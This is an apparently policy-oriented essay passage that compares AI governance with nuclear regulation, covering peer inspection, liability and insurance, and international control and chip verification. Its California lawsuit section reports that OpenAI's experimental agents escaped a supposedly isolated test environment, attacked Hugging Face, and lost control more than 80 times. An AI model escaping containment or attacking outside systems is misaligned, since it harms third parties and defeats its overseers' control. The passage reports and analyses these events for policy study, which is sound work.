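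INPO's main tool is peer inspection. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at a site. The team watches the operators at work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, which makes employees more willing to talk, but shares them with the other chief executives at an annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers.

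Poor grades also cost the power companies money, because their insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers property damage at the plants and requires INPO membership. The power companies own it, so each helps pay for accidents at the others' plants.

The threat of NRC action backs INPO's pressure on plant owners. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom for years without much effect before the NRC closed the plant in 1987. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees concludes that the institute's influence depends heavily on the regulator behind it. In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling to supplement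 government inspection. Even the two together can fail, as they did at Davis-Besse, where neither INPO nor the NRC caught the corrosion in time.

### Whether AI companies have the same supports

AI has only the beginnings of peer inspection. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, shares research and information about threats but does not inspect its members. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. The tests showed that rivals can examine one another, but neither company saw how the other worked inside. Under the accord, each company instead hires its own auditors. According to Gao, Google has proposed a body closer to INPO. It would be independent, with industry backing and federal supervision, and would verify voluntary safety audits.

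Competition makes peer inspection harder for AI. In 1979 most American power companies had local monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another state could not use what he learned to take their customers. But an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn how to build a better product. A permanent staff with no ties to the companies would reduce this problem. Strict limits on what visitors may see would also reduce it, but inspectors who cannot see how a model was trained may miss its worst faults.

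The accord also creates no common insurer, so an AI company with poor controls does not pay its rivals for the extra risk. The companies do share a political risk, because a disaster at one would probably bring harsh laws for all. Power company executives feared the same thing after Three Mile Island, and that fear helped INPO get started. But a company that expects to gain customers from a rival's disgrace has less reason to worry about that rival's safety.

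Government pressure already supports AI audits, though poorly. The Commerce Department can use export law, as Michael has recommended, and the Pentagon can stop buying from a company. Such threats may well persuade a company to hire its auditor on time, but unlike with the NRC's powers, nobody has published what a company must do to avoid them. A nuclear operator knows that a plant with a good safety record will stay open, whereas Anthropic cannot be sure that a good audit would protect it from government pressure over something else.

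### Informal pressure and published law

The best argument for informal pressure is its speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Commission could not fine a developer under those rules until August 2026. Washington's review of GPT-5.6 took less than two weeks. Officials can also respond to dangers that no legislator foresaw, and drop a restriction once it is no longer useful. This argument is generally stronger the less people understand a new risk.

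That flexibility creates uncertainty for companies and their customers. A hospital that builds its software on a model needs some assurance that the model will still be available next month. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who think the benefits of early government access outweigh its drawbacks, predict that doubts about whether new models will remain available may lead large firms to avoid using them at all. Bailey wants clear lines of authority that settle who decides, "on what evidence, with what notice, and with what recourse", and a scale that ties each level of risk to a known response. Under a published standard, officials would also have had to explain why they restricted Fable 5 but not the weaker models with the same vulnerability.

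Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. If officials favoured a company because its chief executive had supported the president, an outsider could not tell this from a response to a real difference in risk. There is no proof that this happened with GPT-5.6, and both OpenAI and Anthropic faced restrictions. But Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon, received an order, while OpenAI received only a request. A published test would also help honest officials answer suspicions of favouritism.

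Informal pressure is also hard to challenge in court. Courts normally review an agency's final decisions, and a phone call asking a company to wait may not count as one. The Supreme Court has sometimes ruled against informal pressure, however. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, and police officers visited to ask what the distributors had done about them. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributors were legally free to ignore the lists. An AI company could cite the case if it persuaded a court that releasing a model is a form of speech, but it would first have to be willing to sue officials whose goodwill it needed for its next release.

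Some secrecy is legitimate, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and hackers could learn which attacks work. This justifies classifying the test material, but not the definition of a covered model, the time limit or the name of the official in charge. The NRC already divides its rules this way. It publishes the duty to defend a plant against defined attackers but keeps the details of their weapons and numbers secret.

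A statute could also let officials act almost as quickly. When the NRC orders an immediate shutdown, it must give its reasons in writing, and the owner can demand a hearing and then go to court. A similar law for AI would let officials stop a release immediately but require them to defend the decision within, say, two weeks.

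## Liability: who pays after a disaster

Victims can sue an AI company even if no regulator supervises it. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm to others, gives a company a reason to be careful without an official having to tell it how. That incentive is much weaker when the harm would cost more than the company owns. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s.

### The Price-Anderson Act

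In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a study from its Brookhaven laboratory estimating that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would offer reactor owners only about $60 million of cover. Power companies and their suppliers did not want to build reactors if a single accident could ruin them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. It required owners to buy the available insurance and promised another $500 million from the government, and victims could claim nothing beyond that.

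Congress began replacing the government's share with payments from the industry in 1975. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give the current figures:

1. The owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.
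2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. An owner pays even if its own plant had nothing to do with the accident.
3. If that is not enough, each owner pays a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Above roughly $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to pay the remaining victims and where to find the money.

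An accident at one reactor that did $30 billion of damage would go through these layers as follows:

| Layer | Who pays | Payment | Damage still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | The insurers | $0.5 billion | $29.5 billion |
| Shared payment | Owners of 95 reactors, $158 million each | $15.0 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, $7.9 million each | $0.75 billion | $13.7 billion |
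| Above the cap | Whoever Congress chooses | Unknown | Up to $13.7 billion |

Victims might wait years for their money, because the law limits the shared payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year. At that rate the owners would need almost seven years to pay their full share.

In return for the cap, the owners must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. They also take on the liability of their suppliers. After the accident at Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and no American accident has yet cost more than the first layer covers.

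Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay to insure the worst accidents. Damage to the public from the Fukushima disaster has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors, would be capped at $47.8 billion, which would leave at least $42 billion for Congress to consider. The yearly value of the subsidy is hard to estimate because it depends on the probability of accidents that have hardly ever happened. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor, but two other economists later corrected their method and got $2.3 million.

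The Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It reasoned partly that victims were more certain of payment under the Act than if they sued a power company that might go bankrupt. The ruling would help Congress defend a similar cap for AI.

### How ordinary liability applies to AI

AI has no equivalent of Price-Anderson, so victims mostly depend on state law. In a negligence case, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. There is little agreement about what reasonable care means for an AI developer, whereas courts know what it means for a surgeon or lorry driver. The safety frameworks that companies publish may help plaintiffs, because a company that broke its own rules will find it hard to claim that those rules were unreasonable.

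Product liability can be easier to prove than negligence, because a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. But American courts have often treated software as a service or as speech rather than as a product. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* notes that the state's treatment of ChatGPT as a defective product is unusual and could set a precedent. The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI.

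Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. If a criminal uses code from a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer can blame the criminal or argue that another model would have written the same code. A defendant would want evidence like Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 dispute, in which eight other models produced the same exploit. The developer also holds most of the records that might prove the hospital's case, and there might be no records if the criminal had downloaded an open-weight model. Many states also bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a shop that lost a week's sales because an AI attack had disabled its bank would probably recover nothing.

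### California's suit against OpenAI

Some of these difficulties disappear when the developer runs the model itself. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

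On 16 November, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. In the complaint, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

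Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, on the theory that OpenAI deceived the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. He also relies on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a state stop conduct that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

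The state also wants OpenAI to return money that people lost and to pay $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for a company worth $850 billion. But a court could count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

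Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held that three companies had to pay towards removing lead paint from old houses, because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment, ruling that the doctrine did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta's case has an advantage over both, since OpenAI was running the agents itself when they attacked. If Bonta wins, the judge may have to write something like licence conditions for a single company, after the accident and without help from the NRC's engineers.

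A coalition of 15 other states has demanded more information from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### A company that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court awards, and even OpenAI would be judgment-proof after a large enough disaster. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose that a safeguard costing $50 million would reduce the chance of an equally costly man-made epidemic by 1 in 100,000. The expected benefits would be:

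For society: $16 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $160 million

For the company's owners: $850 billion ÷ 100,000 = $8.5 million

The safeguard would benefit society by three times what it costs, but owners who cared only about money would not buy it, even if they were certain a court would hold the company fully liable. Victims would probably not get the full $850 billion, because the company's shares would collapse after the disaster.

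Liability gives companies much better incentives when they can pay for the losses they cause. BP survived the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which cost it about $65 billion. The leading AI companies are rich enough to pay for most ordinary accidents and some very large ones.

### What insurers cover

Insurance could add to what a company is able to pay, but insurers are withdrawing from AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries to other people and damage to their property, and through policies for professional mistakes. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Many other policies do not mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports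 that insurers and customers could end up disputing whether those policies cover it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over the new exclusions too.

In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that most companies have not bought separate AI policies and that many have lost cover without noticing. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a financial interest in the problem. Some specialist cover does exist, however. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies that cover businesses for costly mistakes by their AI tools.

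Insurers worry that many customers will claim at once. An insurer that gives 10,000 companies $1 million of cover each can easily pay 50 claims a year. If all 10,000 use the same model and it has a serious fault, the insurer could owe $10 billion in a week.

AI developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers are able to pay (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that the government should help build an AI insurance market and that good insurance would speed up the use of AI.

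Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act provides separate cover. Customers whose policies exclude AI have no similar replacement for the cover they lose.

### Proposals to change the rules

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model state bill that would apply this rule to catastrophic harm from frontier models. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. A second model bill from the institute would extend ordinary product liability to AI. Courts would decide whether a model was defective based on factors such as human control, security and testing before release. A 2025 bill on the Senate Judiciary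 Committee's website likewise defines an AI system as a product.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That reply is incomplete, because developers also create benefits they cannot charge for. If a model saves users $10 billion, earns its maker $1 billion and does $2 billion of harm, society gains but the maker loses money under strict liability. This is a reason to limit strict liability to severe harms, as the model bill does.

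The SAFE AI Act would add a liability rule for unintended actions by models. This would fill a gap, because the main federal hacking law covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, already stops developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. But a rule about unintended actions would not help much when a model does what a criminal asks.

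Other members of Congress also want to make suits easier. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

Some bills would instead protect developers who disclose more. The federal RISE Act would shield them from certain lawsuits if they published information such as their training data sources and known failures, according to VentureBeat's *RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go further by protecting a developer after an incident that killed or seriously injured 100 people, or did $1 billion of property damage, if it had published safety reports and had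 not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, according to *AI liability Illinois bill could turn reports into immunity*. The bill is a much worse deal for the public than Price-Anderson, which capped reactor owners' liability only if they guaranteed money for victims and gave up most of their defences.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), by the researcher Cristian Trout, proposes the closest AI version of Price-Anderson. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophic events, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to monitor the developers and press for stricter rules, as they have done in nuclear power. Compulsory insurance would also stop a company from putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with no assets. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditors, examined a similar problem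 in nuclear power. Some reactors belonged to limited liability companies whose parent companies did not normally have to pay their debts, so the insurers asked for guarantees.

The amounts insured would still be small. After almost 70 years of covering nuclear sites, insurers will sell each site no more than $500 million of cover, which is 1/32,000 of the estimated $16 trillion cost of covid-19. A shared industry fund could raise more. If five AI developers each promised $20 billion, the fund could pay for a disaster as expensive as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but only 0.6% of an epidemic as expensive as covid-19. Sharing the bill would give the developers a good reason to monitor one another's safety. However, a disaster at one of them would probably reduce the value of all five just when the fund needed their money.

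Only a government could cover larger losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a European nuclear liability treaty that combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. It also warns that insurers and governments may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. The United States has also backed private insurance outside nuclear power. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, Congress required them to offer that coverage again and agreed to share the largest losses.

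Another 2024 paper by Trout, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging for the government guarantee, because a free one would encourage recklessness. Each developer would have to buy cover from the government at a price based on a survey of experts about that developer's risks. For a $16 trillion disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the fair price would be $160 million a year. If the experts put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the price would be $16 billion, or nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Because both estimates are defensible, much of the debate about AI risk would shift to the size of the fee.

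The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes extra damages when a smaller accident reveals that a company risked a disaster too large to insure. Suppose that a careless test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $5 million accident and a 1 in a million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 million per test. To recover that amount from the small accidents alone, courts would have to add $100 million to each award:

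1/100 × $100 million = 1/1,000,000 × $1 trillion = $1 million

The Hugging Face attack is the sort of case Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but showed that OpenAI could lose control of many agents at once. The main legal obstacle to Weil's method is *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), in which the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In the example, they would be 20 times the compensation. The method also fails if a catastrophe comes without any smaller accident first.

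### Can liability replace prior approval?

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do. AI developers do understand their risks better, but Shavell also argued that regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both are likely in the worst AI disasters. Compensation would also not help people who had died, and the courts might not be working.

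Liability is a reasonable substitute for prior approval only when the developer can pay for the loss and victims can trace it to the developer. A $200 million hacking incident might meet both conditions, but an engineered epidemic would not. A law could let developers release a model without approval if they had enough insurance to cover the worst harm it could plausibly cause. Someone would first have to estimate that harm, so the most capable models would still need an independent evaluation.

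Congress capped reactor owners' liability in the Price-Anderson Act three years after it had required them to get licences, so the cap was never an alternative to licensing. The NRC still requires insurance as a condition of running a plant. If Congress capped AI companies' liability before requiring licences, it would give up one of the few things it can offer them in return for accepting a licence.

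## International control: the Baruch Plan, the IAEA and proposals for AI

A country's licensing or liability laws cannot stop a company abroad from building a dangerous model. American officials faced a similar problem in 1945. Only the United States had the atomic bomb, but scientists warned that other countries would learn to build one within years, no matter what the American government kept secret.

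### A world owner for dangerous work

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to plan the international control of atomic energy. A board of consultants did most of the planning. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity corporation, led the board, and Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. The board's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would mine uranium, run the plants that made fissile material and do any research on explosives. Nations could do other research and operate power reactors that the consultants considered safe, under the authority's licences and inspection.

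The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, because the consultants did not trust inspection alone. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that if only the authority may mine uranium, a national mine is itself proof of a violation, and inspectors do not have to discover whether the ore is for peaceful purposes. The consultants also thought that able engineers would find policing others a dull career, and that an agency with its own research programme would recognise new ways to cheat.

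The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a warning and would still have plants of their own. The weakest part of the scheme was its assumption that operators could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes to make it useless for bombs. The consultants overestimated how far this was possible.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

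President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but added "condign punishment" for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June, according to the archive of the International Panel on Fissile Materials. He wanted a treaty to ban atomic weapons first and require their destruction within three months, with arrangements for control to follow. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Soviet officials also expected America's friends to hold a majority in the authority, which could then interfere in Soviet industry.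 Without the veto, the same majority could have punished the Soviet Union.

On 31 December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union was expected to veto it in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. Some historians blame Baruch's demand about the veto, but the original version would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he had little reason to stop while the United States had a monopoly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

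### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA, which opened in 1957, is much weaker than the authority Acheson and Lilienthal wanted. It promotes civil nuclear energy and applies safeguards, but the mines and plants belong to states and companies. Its inspectors can go only where a state has agreed to let them. If they find a violation, the agency's board of 35 governments can report it to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch tried to remove.

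The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the agency most of its inspection work. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promised not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

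Iraq violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty while remaining a member. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and checked the material that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Iraq's accounts of its declared material had been largely correct, but the earlier inspectors had not routinely looked beyond the places where that material was kept.

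In 1997 the IAEA therefore introduced the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. A state that accepts it must also report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect dust. A few particles can reveal how far uranium was enriched in a building. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

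### Forecasts and results

In March 1963, when four states had the bomb, President Kennedy feared that there would be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were probably six in 1970 and seven in 1975, after India's first test, and there are nine today. These counts include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA then checked South Africa's account of what it had made.

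The treaty is only part of the reason for this. Many countries went without the bomb because the United States promised to defend them, and it also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. The promise of disarmament has also produced less than other states hoped. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts about 12,300 warheads worldwide, compared with 436 working power reactors, and notes that China is adding to its arsenal.

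Inspection also achieves little if governments ignore or interrupt it. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. It was right, but the United States invaded that month. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

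### Four designs for AI

Four kinds of proposal dominate the debate about international control of AI, and only two of them would need a new international inspectorate.

| Proposal | Who would inspect | What they would examine | How they would find cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An IAEA for AI | An international agency, working through national regulators | National rules and the use of large data centres | By comparing national reports with chip sales and audits |
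| A US-led standards body | Government testing centres such as CAISI | Models before release | By repeating one another's tests |
| A treaty limiting training | International inspectors | Chip clusters and training runs | Through chip tracking, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections on demand |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival states' spies | The other side's largest AI projects | Through espionage and satellite images |

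Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to oversee national regulation. Each country would require risk assessments and advance approval for the largest training runs, reports on how data centres are used, and a check before release. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor the national systems. Countries would have an incentive to join because, under Belfield's version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, those without an approved system could not import advanced chips. A UN agency plays a similar role in civil aviation, auditing governments' oversight of airlines rather than the airlines themselves. The AI agency would lose much of its leverage once China could make enough good chips at home.

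A US-led standards body could grow out of the network of government testing centres that the United States convened in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's ten founding members included the European Union, Britain and Japan, but not China. They have run joint tests to learn how to make their results comparable. This body would be the quickest of the four designs to set up, because the members already cooperate and would need no treaty, but it would do the least about a race with China. Belfield's more ambitious idea is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would develop frontier AI together.

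The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to stop the development of superintelligence, which its leaders think would probably kill everyone. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. Members would also have to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence anywhere, including in non-member countries. The annotations explain that this treaty would prevent a threat from arising, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains one that already exists. They cite as a precedent the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which banned such lasers before any army had used them widely.

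The ban on blinding lasers is a weak precedent because armies had many other weapons that could do the same job. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They suggest reconsidering an international monopoly like the one proposed in 1946. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, for the same reason that a ban on national uranium mines is easier to enforce than a rule about what the mines are used for, but states might have to give up some sovereignty. They conclude that it is too early to say whether a monopoly, verified limits or non-proliferation is most feasible.

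*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence without a treaty. If one state seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The paper predicts that this threat would discourage any such attempt, and recommends building data centres away from cities.

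Sabotaging an AI laboratory is more like Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor at Tuwaitha than like nuclear deterrence. A saboteur has to strike first and on uncertain intelligence, whereas a nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Saddam Hussein responded to the bombing by expanding the secret enrichment work that inspectors found ten years later. A bombed AI laboratory might also have copies of its model weights elsewhere.

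### How inspectors might catch a secret training run

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes a method for data centres that a state has declared:

1. At unpredictable moments, each chip records a digital fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer later gives inspectors a record of the training that the chips supposedly did.
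3. The inspectors repeat small parts of that training and check whether the fingerprints match.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose that a declared data centre has 100,000 chips and that 1,000 of them, or 1%, are working on a forbidden model. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 1,000 is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This method would not help with undeclared sites, which were the problem in Iraq. The low limit in the institute's draft makes that problem harder. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, 1,000 hidden chips could perform 10^24 operations in about a month. They would fit in an ordinary warehouse and draw around 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,000 homes. A treaty with a limit of 10^26 operations would be easier to verify but would permit far more dangerous models.

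Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, places AI between the nuclear and biological cases. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspectorate, partly because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and because factories are full of commercial secrets. With AI, thousands of advanced chips in one place are at least a large physical object.

Governments may refuse even workable inspections. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses for a rival to exploit (cited in Lamberth and Scharre, 2023). An inspector who learns how a data centre is wired might help an air force or hackers to attack it. The case studies of nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and of export controls in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also treat the balance between transparency and security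 as a central problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) and, more briefly, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) examine how states could check compliance with AI agreements.

### Whether restraint is rational

The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose that winning it is worth 10 to a state and losing it −10, that mutual restraint is worth 0, and that losing control of AI would cost each state 100. A state that races while its rival holds back can expect:

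With a 5% chance of disaster: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

With a 20% chance of disaster: 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 100 = −12

If the risk of disaster is 5%, the state gains by cheating. At 20%, it does better to hold back as long as its rival does. The turning point is about 9%. But a state that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result, a payoff of −28 at 20% risk, compared with −20 if it joins the race and a second competitor does not make disaster more likely. Leaders who believed the risk was 20% would therefore still want proof that the other side was keeping its word. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that states can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can check.

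Ferguson reaches a similar conclusion from Cold War history. He wants the United States and China to use their joint lead to create a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He thinks China should want arms control now because it is behind and fears an American cyberattack. He worries that China might otherwise try to take control of Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

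The history of 1946 counts against part of this argument, because the Soviet Union was also behind and afraid, and it chose to catch up. Ferguson acknowledges that Moscow was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up. His regime would also have to take effect quickly. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, while negotiators took about three years to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A US-Chinese agreement would have a better chance if it set the same limits for both sides than if it preserved an American lead.

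### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI but have agreed to very little that anyone could verify. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to start AI safety talks. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that such talks would also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of the discussion.

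Trump and Xi Jinping accepted the idea at the White House that week. Both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, though the subject is "Super Intelligence" in the American text and AI in the Chinese one, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails.

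A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more precise. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

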